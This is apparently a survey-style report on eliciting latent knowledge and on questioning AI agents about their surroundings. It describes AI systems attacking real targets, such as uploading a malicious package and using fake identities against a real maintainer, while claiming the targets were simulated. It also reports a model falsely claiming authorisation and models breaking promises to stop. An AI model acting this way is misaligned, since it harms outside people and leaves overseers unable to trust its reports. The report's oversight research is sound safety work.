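Experimenters took a more direct approach by building models that gave wrong answers in known circumstances, then trying to recover the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues took eight open models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They trained each one separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which produced 96 models.

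Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one set, the model had to say whether a sum was correct, and with Bob in the prompt it accepted a sum only if the first digit was one too high.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple formulas that use the numbers inside a network as it processes a question to score how likely a statement is to be true. For the hardest test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's most difficult ones. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement higher than a false one. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and a perfect probe would get 1.

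| Probe | Score on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's wrong answers, tested on Bob's questions | 0.53 |
| Best method, trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's questions | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers, tested on Alice's questions | 0.87 |

The best method recovered about three quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest scores. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. A separate detector, which had seen only Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

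These probes behaved much like direct translators, although their training data would also have fitted a probe that predicted the model's output. This supports the view that honest generalisation can happen without a worst-case solution. However, while probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, those on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's errors.

The test was also easier than the vault because its questions concerned subjects such as arithmetic and geography, for which the models and the researchers could use the same concepts. Each model had learned to give the right answers for Alice, so the researchers had good reason to think it knew them.

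Another experiment from 2023 resembled the vault example more closely. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, introduced four datasets in which several measurements can all be wrong at once. In one, the vault is a list in a short computer program, and the diamond is an item on the list. Some lines of code act as a thief and others as a guard. The program then measures the hardness and shine of the vault's contents and checks whether a printed description includes the word "Diamond". Code that removes the diamond can also leave a hard rock in its place and change the other two measurements.

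The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements. They also gave it simple examples known to contain no tampering, but did not label which of the harder examples contained tampering. The task was to distinguish cases where the diamond was really there from cases where all the measurements wrongly indicated that it was.

One of the better methods uses failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. A probe can learn what such cases look like inside the network, then search for the same signs where all three measurements agree.

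On the vault programs, four methods did better than simple baselines, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. On a set of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, the best method still fell far short of such a detector. The methods did worst on the most realistic set, where the task was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, and none of them brought a significant improvement.

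Roger and colleagues attribute the poor result on programs mainly to the model's weak grasp of the task. It had trouble predicting the test results, and even a detector trained on the true answers did badly. A better elicitation method would not have helped much, because the model had little knowledge to elicit. The experiment also didn't include an AI that had learned to tamper, since the researchers set up all the examples themselves.

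### Results from 2025 and 2026

In later experiments, described in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret but refuse to reveal it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions in its prompt, and the third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

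The most effective method was to begin the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also worked well. When the auditor started with direct questions about the secret, these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Every method in the main comparison largely failed to uncover the secret word, although asking for it in another language improved the results.

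Methods that read the models' internal states also helped in those two settings, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its internal states may contain no trace of the secret. An overseer using these methods to learn about a hidden event may therefore do better to examine the model while it works on a task to which the event is relevant.

Such methods can also look better than they are. In a draft of the study, the researchers trained two of the kinds of model on little besides the secret. This left unusually strong traces inside the networks, so methods that read those traces worked unrealistically well. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. The same group earlier reported success with a secret-word model in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*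 (2025), and results from any narrowly trained model need a similar check.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using models that already withheld information because of censorship. Asking the same model to judge whether its own answer was deceptive worked well for detecting lies. Probes were a faster alternative that took less compute. Additional honesty training improved lie detection for one Qwen model but not for another.

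*MechELK* (2026) combines several ways of reading a network to locate parts that seem to carry knowledge, test whether they affect the answer, and use them to bring the knowledge out. The method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Before relying on such a method, an overseer would also need to know how often it reports knowledge the model does not have.

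Harris and colleagues tried to train honesty directly, by telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator was. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Correcting a wrong answer always earned 1 point. Wrongly agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and a label in the prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, they gave the model a new label describing an evaluator who could not be swayed.

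With this label, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Labels assigned at random made almost no difference. But only six of the nine training runs produced the improvement.

The method also requires developers to know where their feedback is unreliable, so it is better suited to known weaknesses than to false beliefs that nobody has noticed. Developers who wrongly believe that a log shows every error would label their feedback as reliable, and the training would teach the model that a reliable evaluator rewards hidden errors.

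A model may also be unable to report something that affects its own behaviour. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 models while the models were writing them. Every model assigned lower probability to the words that followed, so the change had registered internally. Yet almost none of the models reported that someone had altered the text. When they mentioned the oddity, they explained it innocently, for example as a typing error or a joke. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing. These results suggest that a model can give a false account without lying, and that rewarding honest answers may not bring out everything a network represents, although the benchmark did not test hidden events in an environment.

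### Whether the AI has the right answer

All of this work assumes, as Mallen and colleagues state, that the AI is knowledgeable even though its behaviour cannot be trusted. Elicitation can bring out an answer that a model has, but it cannot correct a wrong one. Friedl and colleagues therefore distinguish honest answers, which give what the AI considers most probable, from truthful answers, which match the facts. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent in suitable environments, provided that the agent is in a position to work out the right answer. If a weather station's wind gauge jams and the AI has no way to tell, the AI can honestly report that there is no wind during a storm.

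In the vault example, the predictor has to represent the tampering, so it contains at least part of the answer. But once the camera no longer shows the room, the video is the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond, so training the predictor on video doesn't reward it for tracking the diamond. Evaluators should therefore ask whether the camera still shows the room, as well as where the diamond is.

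Agents often have less information than this predictor. The agent that installs CUDA and discards the error messages knows it discarded them, but may not know whether the installation worked. An honest agent would report both what it did and what it doesn't know, and tell the evaluator to check the installation. An agent that is mistaken about its surroundings might not give that warning. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the live internet was a simulation. If it believed this, even an honest report would have misled its overseers.

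## Testing whether an agent's account of its surroundings can be trusted

The right fix depends on whether Claude Mythos 5 honestly believed that the live internet was a simulation. If it did, its overseers might only need to correct the prompt and the network. If it believed this because the belief let it continue, or carried on without caring whether the internet was real, it could cause similar harm even with a correct prompt.

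In July 2026, Anthropic largely accepted the models' account and blamed operational faults more than alignment. Its prompts had told the models they were offline, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had read the chain of thought in the transcripts, interrupted the model with questions, replayed edited transcripts, and examined the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works. AISI had been more cautious about its own incident, writing in August that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

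### What Mythos 5 wrote during the run

Mythos 5's plan would have made sense inside the exercise. The model had read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. If the model registered the package's name and published malicious code under it, the employee would install that code. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, with a simulated PyPI in place of the real one.

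When PyPI's protection against bots got in the way, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but decided that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, its reasons were that it did not recognise the authorities that had certified the websites' identities and that the system clocks showed the year 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. The model never seriously returned to the question, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

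To see whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each tool output to a separate instance of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly treated the outputs that way for about 1% of actions, described them as part of the simulation for 72%, and took no position for 27%. The 1% represents three cases, but three is under 0.2% of the run's 1,881 actions, so the percentages probably cover only some of those actions.

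The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias, because the separate instances had not read the prompt, which contained a false statement about internet access, and the researchers asked them directly to choose between real and simulated. An agent that trusts its prompt will reasonably discount some contrary evidence. But Mythos 5 had written that a real upload would be wrong, so it had a strong reason to check whether the environment was real, and it never did so systematically.

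A chain of thought can also be incomplete. Anthropic still trusts reading the chain of thought and asking direct questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the results of these methods.

### What it answered when interrupted

Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 by cutting a copy of the transcript at a chosen point, inserting a message from a human and sampling a reply. The researchers asked at many points whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, around action 70, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

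The share then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, around action 1,690. In a compaction, software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model has room to continue. The compaction didn't change whether the model's surroundings were real, so an overseer who asked only once could have received one answer or its opposite, depending on when they asked.

Mythos 5's answers also varied with the supposed audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. An agent that adjusts its answers to its audience, as the human simulator in the vault example does, would show this kind of difference. The difference is modest, since most of the private answers still denied any possible harm.

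When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

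An agent's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that models often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?" A pointed question can suggest a possibility the agent had not considered, so its answer may describe a view it formed when asked rather than the one it acted on.

### What it did when the evidence changed

To test behaviour directly, Anthropic edited the transcript just before a decision, reran the model from that point, and compared its actions with those in unedited replays. When a replay lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs, so nothing reached the internet.

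At action 67, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action 58, when the model was still exploring, neither signs of reality nor signs of simulation clearly changed its actions.

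The researchers then added one line to a tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these replays, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

The reminder of the exercise's scope, described earlier, also worked, but only briefly. The share of replays in which the model stopped fell from 90% to 55% after a single turn of its own work. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also biased how the model interpreted new evidence. It saw the same pattern in the two other models it studied in depth.

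Replays do not depend on the model's honesty, but the edits may be unconvincing. The model also starts with a record of its earlier misconduct, which may make it more likely to continue misbehaving than in a fresh run.

### What its activations suggested

Anthropic used two tools to compare the model's words with its internal state. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in a paragraph of text, and the template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the activations that usually come before a given word.

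Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that the surroundings were simulated. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

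These results are weak evidence of hidden doubt. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same signal appears when an environment really is simulated. The autoencoder also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but this may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

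### Two models that erred differently

The same methods gave a different picture of the internal research model and Claude Opus 4.7.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its account of the target | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| What it checked | Nothing systematically | Whether the internet was real, at length | Almost nothing about permission |
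| Evidence with little effect on its actions | Genuine certificate details | A real company's name, in most replays | A record showing that the company was years old |
| What stopped the attack in replays | A plain statement that the host was real | Reasoning that began by stating the target was real | A note from the operator forbidding access |

The internal research model wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on whether the internet was real, and ran tests. Some results were misleading, such as replies that seemed too fast to have come from a distant server. A separate instance judged that 66% of the evidence indicated the real internet, but the model had read only 31% of it that way during the run. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so its mistake was not a fluke, even though it had looked for evidence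 on both sides.

Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted the bias when questioned. It conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of them it also changed its conclusion to say that the internet was real. But its promises were less reliable. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses. It then carried on in 210 of those 225, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

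The July account treated this model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but it was probably luck. The model rarely stopped in the replays mentioned earlier, and it never did when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, so the name mattered. When the researchers added an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its original target.

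Opus 4.7 correctly answered 89% of the time that the company it was attacking was real, but 75% of the time it wrongly claimed to have authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, the model admitted every time that it had none. In replays, it acted on the company's system in some way about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to this rate, but a banner forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read from the system without changing anything. An overseer who asked this model only whether its target was real would usually have received a correct answer and missed its false claim of authorisation.

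### AISI's replays of its own incident

In August, AISI disclosed an attack by Mythos 5 on a public software project. During the run, the model had called the project's maintainers "personas". In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's replays of the run from the point where the model was about to submit malicious code. The researchers gave the model a compacted summary of its work so far, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were real people outside the exercise and that the attack would not help to reach the flag. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

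Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparations as well as attempts. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25. With so few replays, the true rate with that section could be anywhere from 4% to 30%.

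The replays may somewhat overstate how stubborn the model would be elsewhere. The edited summary still listed the attack plan among its next steps, so its instructions conflicted. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits on scope would usually appear in the prompt, not in a summary. The tool results were also simulated, which could have made a claim of simulation reasonable, but Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 9% of the replays.

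Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 of the model's arguments that they considered clearly invalid, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on this question, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took as a sign of a planted target, but many human programmers have such files. Another argument was that a properly designed exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for that conclusion.

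Researchers also ran a test that does not depend on judging arguments. They questioned the model after every turn of the 25 replays that had all 16 clarifications. The longer it worked on the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed the tool results without seeing the model's reasoning. It found that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays and supported a link in only one. If Opus 5 judged correctly, the model's stated view was moving away from the evidence.

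Other models also attacked after saying that the attack would harm real people. Six of seven showed this mismatch between answer and action when asked whether a real person would be harmed, but only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed it when asked whether the maintainer was real.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's report. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's use of fake identities to pressure a maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". This dishonesty towards the maintainer doesn't settle whether the model was also misrepresenting its beliefs to its overseers, because inventing identities could be a permitted tactic against a simulated person.

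The two organisations disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was better training or a greater ability to notice a test. In a wider set of simulated hacking tests, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

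AISI and Anthropic shared findings while they worked, so their matching conclusions about Mythos 5 are weaker evidence than two separate investigations would have been. The METR reviews would be a more independent check. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident, so others can check Anthropic's reading of the chain of thought.

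### Honest error, biased reasoning or indifference

If Mythos 5 had simply made an honest error, better evidence should have changed its actions as well as its words. The false prompt and the single plain statement that ended the original plan both support the honest-error explanation. The weaker evidence counts against it, because Mythos 5 did not hesitate more often after writing that its target might be real, as an honestly mistaken model should.

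Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. This would explain why separate instances read the same outputs so differently, why the model retreated from its admissions, and why its answers in AISI's replays moved away from the evidence. But it cannot fully explain attacks in situations where the model, when asked separately, said that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have affected its answers to questions more than its behavior during long tasks.

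If the model was indifferent, its actions did not depend on whether the target was real. The unchanged rate at action 67 and the 25 attacks despite 16 clarifications support this explanation. So do five passages in Anthropic's transcript where the model noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though none of those steps was harmful. But an indifferent agent would have had no reason to look for a simulated place to upload its package after learning that PyPI was real.

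The explanation that fits best is that the model both interpreted unclear evidence in favour of its task and gave too little weight to the harm it would cause if it was wrong. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, describing the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. The evidence for a deliberate lie is weaker. Anthropic found no sign in the chain of thought that the model knew it was being misleading, although some of the model's answers contradicted each other and so could not all have been honest.

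The two sets of replays seem to conflict, since one line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's but 16 clarifications failed to in AISI's. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan, whereas AISI's clarifications were spread through a summary of an attack already under way. This is plausible because the scope reminder's effect faded quickly, but nobody has tested it by moving the same sentence between the two positions.

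Anthropic found two likely contributors in training, but no single cause. The first is that many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website or application was simulated, which was true in those cases. Some of these tasks had no working solution. The second is that Anthropic dropped some early environments from the final training that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was blocked. Anthropic now thinks this was a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such environments averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

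### How to question an agent

An agent's statement is good evidence only if the agent would be much less likely to make it when it is false. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that a test is offline, and the agent reports that it is in a simulation. The internal research model reached that conclusion in 75% of replays although it was on the real internet. If it would reach the same conclusion 95% of the time in an actual simulation, the report multiplies the overseer's odds by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, which raises their confidence from 90% to only 92%. If the agent reported a simulation only 10% of the time when it was on the real internet, the report would raise their confidence to almost 99%.

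The questioning itself should use copies of the transcript and simulated tools, with the original run stopped. These steps combine what worked in the two investigations:

1. **Establish the facts from outside the transcript.** Look up in the network log which addresses the agent contacted, find out who owns them, and ask the people who built the test what they authorised. Without these facts, nobody can mark the agent's answers right or wrong.
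2. **Vary the wording and the timing.** Begin with an open question, then ask separately whether the target is real, whether anyone could be harmed, and who gave permission. Repeat the questions at several points, including before and after each compaction.
3. **Ask a fresh instance.** Show it the tool outputs one at a time, then again with the original prompt. If it changes its answer when it sees the prompt, the prompt is part of the problem. If it reads the evidence correctly both times, the cause is more likely to be something in the agent's own earlier work.
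4. **Change the evidence and see what the agent does.** Compare unedited replays with ones that contain signs of a real target, a plain statement that it is real, and a statement that access is forbidden. Run each version many times. Even 25 attacks in 25 replays are compatible with a true rate of about 89%.
5. **Offer a way to stop.** An agent that takes it may have continued mainly because it had no accepted way to give up.

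The results point to different repairs.

| Result | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Better evidence corrects both the answers and the actions | Honest error | Correct the prompt and the environment |
| A fresh instance reads the evidence correctly, but the agent explains it away | Biased reasoning | Disregard the agent's account of its surroundings; state the facts in its latest instructions; change its training |
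| The agent admits that the target is real and carries on | Indifference to harm, or a false belief about permission | Ask who gave permission; if forbidding access doesn't stop it, rely on barriers and further training |

However, an agent may behave well in a replay only because it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because, in 89% of runs in their wider set of tests, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Overseers should therefore search the agent's reasoning in replays for such suspicions and report those runs separately. If most runs contain them, the agent's behaviour, good or bad, doesn't reliably show what it would do in a real system.

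During a live run, overseers have to rely on simple rules about network connections, because these tests take hundreds of replays and are too slow to guide a decision.

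## Finding out what the evaluator believes

Feedback from an evaluator who is wrong about an agent's surroundings may still be useful to someone who knows what the mistake was. Lang and Forré propose attributing the feedback to the event the evaluator believed had happened, instead of the one that did. When the robot hand described earlier won approval for what looked like a grasp, standard training rewarded holding the hand in front of the object. Someone who knows about the mistake can conclude that the evaluator values grasping, and reward grasping instead.

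### Crediting feedback to the believed event

Lang and Forré describe each attempt by the features that matter to the evaluator. The true feature map, λ, gives the strength of each feature f in an attempt s. If R_f is how much the evaluator values that feature, the true return is

G(s) = Σ λ_f(s) · R_f

The feature belief function, ε, gives the strength of each feature that the evaluator believes in after seeing an observation o. The resulting score is the observation return:

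G_O(o) = Σ ε_f(o) · R_f

A belief model consists of the features, λ, ε and any limits on which values R_f are plausible. Someone who knows this model and the scores can look for values R_f that reproduce the scores. They can then combine those values with λ to calculate the true return of any attempt, including attempts the evaluator would misjudge.

Suppose the robot hand is in front of a ball, and the evaluator, sure that the hand has grasped it, gives a score of 1.

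| | Ball grasped | Hand in front |
|---|---|---|
| What happened (λ) | 0 | 1 |
| What the evaluator believes (ε) | 1 | 0 |

Without the belief model, training credits the score to what happened, so R_front = 1 and the agent learns to hold its hand in front of the ball. With the belief model, the equation is

1 · R_grasp + 0 · R_front = 1

so R_grasp = 1. But R_front drops out of the equation, and any value fits. If the training system happened to settle on a value of 3, the agent would still hold its hand in front of the ball.

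We can find R_front only if the evaluator believes at least once that the hand might be in front. More videos that look like a grasp would not help, even if some showed real grasps. Suppose a clearer video leaves the evaluator thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, and they score it 0.5. Then 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · R_front = 0.5, so R_front is 0, and training can now favor real grasps.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the evaluator's feedback leaves only one possible true return for each attempt. This holds whenever the features of every possible attempt are a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of the features the evaluator attributes to observations. Here, the features of "hand in front" are twice those the evaluator attributes to the unclear video minus those attributed to the apparent grasp, so its return is 2 · 0.5 − 1 = 0.

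If a model is incomplete, different return functions fit the same feedback. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them, so the scores fit a return function that rewards security flaws. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw that the evaluator notices, removes this ambiguity, even though the evaluator still overlooks the first flaw.

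Evaluators therefore need to recognise each kind of problem only some of the time. Developers could plant an obvious example of each kind in the material they ask evaluators to score. Prior knowledge can also replace some of the feedback. If developers already know that two features have equal and opposite values, a score that reveals one value also reveals the other.

### What remains undetermined when the beliefs are known

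Lang and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result, Theorem 5.2, for an evaluator who compares pairs of attempts. It assumes that the training system knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, knows how the evaluator chooses, and has unlimited comparisons. Another return function G̃ then fits the same choices as the true one, G, if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

The constant c is harmless, as before, but G′ can change which policy is best. G′ is any change in the returns that could result from changing the rewards for states and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation, so the evaluator's choices stay the same. In the paper's notation, G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ, where the matrix B contains the evaluator's beliefs and Γ turns rewards for states into returns. If zero is the only such change, the feedback determines G up to a constant.

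In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, adding 10 to the value of one and subtracting 10 from the other changes none of the choices. A training system given the evaluator's beliefs could still assign an extremely high value to success with error messages turned off. In the NumPy example, by contrast, the feedback and the beliefs together determine the return function.

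Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training in both examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. They fitted rewards that reproduced the evaluator's choices when averaged over those beliefs, then computed the best policy for these rewards.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a blank log | Standard training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
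| CUDA, 0.5 | p_hide = 0.5 | Try CUDA, hide errors | Try CUDA, hide errors | Try CUDA, log errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | p_hide = 0.9 | Try CUDA, log errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 0.5 | p_default = 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 0.5 | p_default = 0.1 | Install with a long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard training found it in none. Belief-aware training failed in one CUDA case because knowing the evaluator's beliefs was not enough to determine how they valued a success with hidden errors. The other CUDA case was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results.

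Those two results are still encouraging, because they came from the same evaluators and logs as standard training. But belief-aware training can also do harm where ambiguity remains. In an example from Lang and colleagues, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard training, which maximises J_obs.

### When the belief model is slightly wrong

In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors in cases without ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return function is at most

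ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where ‖G‖ is the size of the true return function. Q depends on the evaluator's beliefs, and it can be large when very different return functions would produce almost the same feedback.

In the robot hand example, suppose grasping the object is worth 1, being in front of it is worth 0, and the evaluator scores two videos. In both rows of the table, the assumed confidence is wrong by 10 percentage points for each video.

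| Evaluator's real confidence in a grasp | Assumed confidence | Inferred value of grasping | Inferred value of being in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 90% and 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 |
| 90% and 80% | 80% and 90% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

In the first row, the inferred values are close to the true ones. In the second, the training system wrongly assigns a higher value to being in front. Evaluators should therefore see observations that lead them to clearly different beliefs, because feedback based on similar beliefs magnifies small errors.

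A belief model can also use different features from the true one. Lang and Forré say that one belief model covers another if it can represent every pair of true returns and scores that the other can. A complete model that covers the true one leads to the correct return function, even if it uses different features.

In their example, a hand has to press a button in a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below, cannot see how far up the hand and the button are, and cares about their relative position but not the orientation of the scene. A training system can use the exact positions as features and still determine the return function from the feedback, provided it assumes that rotated or mirrored scenes have equal value. It needs this assumption because the evaluator cannot tell some mirrored scenes apart.

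### Building a belief model from an AI model

Nobody can write out every feature an evaluator might care about in an agent's work. Lang and Forré therefore suggest using the numbers inside a large pretrained AI model as features. Other researchers have found that weighted sums of these numbers often correspond to human concepts, so such a model might cover the evaluator's beliefs.

One version of the model would read the full record of an attempt and take the place of λ. Another would read what the evaluator saw and take the place of ε. Developers would train a simple formula to predict the evaluator's scores from the second version's internal numbers, then apply it to the first version's numbers to estimate the attempt's true return.

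The second version has to miss whatever the evaluator misses. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to achieve this:

- If the evaluator only lacks information, and a more capable observer could infer nothing more from what they saw, use the same model for both versions but show the second one only the evaluator's observations.
- If the evaluator also lacks expertise, instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or train it further to do so.
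- Use an earlier, less capable version of the model, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as the evaluator.

The first method needs only a small change to ordinary training. The reward model would learn from the same partial records the evaluator saw, then judge complete ones. The other two are more speculative, because instructions can change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, models gave systematically wrong answers while their middle layers tended to represent the correct ones. A model like that might represent the security flaw the evaluator missed, and training would again attribute the evaluator's approval to the flaw.

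Lang and Forré also cite a more hopeful result, in which a model trained to predict how people behave in experiments developed internal states that help predict human brain activity. But neither result tests their proposal. They call their ideas preliminary, report no experiments with them, and recommend starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, as Lang and colleagues did.

The proposal also assumes that the version replacing λ understands the attempt correctly. For example, a model that cannot tell whether code is secure cannot supply a feature for security. The proposal also requires a way to translate the model's internal numbers into the evaluator's concepts, which is a form of the ontology identification problem.

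### Inferring mistaken beliefs from actions

People's beliefs about how something works also affect how they use it. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a way to infer a person's beliefs about how actions change the environment. The method assumes that an action that looks like a mistake may be sensible given what the person expects it to do.

The method starts with tasks whose goals are already known. The probability that a person in state s takes action a is

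P(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, a′)

where the sum covers all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is how good the action seems to the person. It is the average of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows, over the next states the person expects. The method searches for the expectations that make the observed actions most probable.

One task is not enough to infer what a person thinks their actions do, because if the target never changes, anything they do is consistent with believing that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different targets. In some experiments, they also assumed that the effect a person expects from each action is one that some action can actually produce.

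In simulations, the method recovered the false beliefs that the researchers had given artificial users. It also made it possible to learn those users' goals from their misguided actions, which a standard method that assumed the users' beliefs were correct failed to do. A method that tried to learn goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first.

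Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site using its engines. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Using their method, the researchers found that the players' actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. An assistance program then used the inferred model of the game to predict what each player expected an action to do, and chose the action that would come closest to producing that effect in the real game.

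With assistance, players made successful landings significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. These results suggest that the inferred beliefs were useful, but they don't confirm that the beliefs were accurate, since nobody knew what the players believed. Assistance made the spacecraft about 30% slower on average, which may have made it easier to control. Players may also have understood the game correctly but been unable to plan quickly enough.

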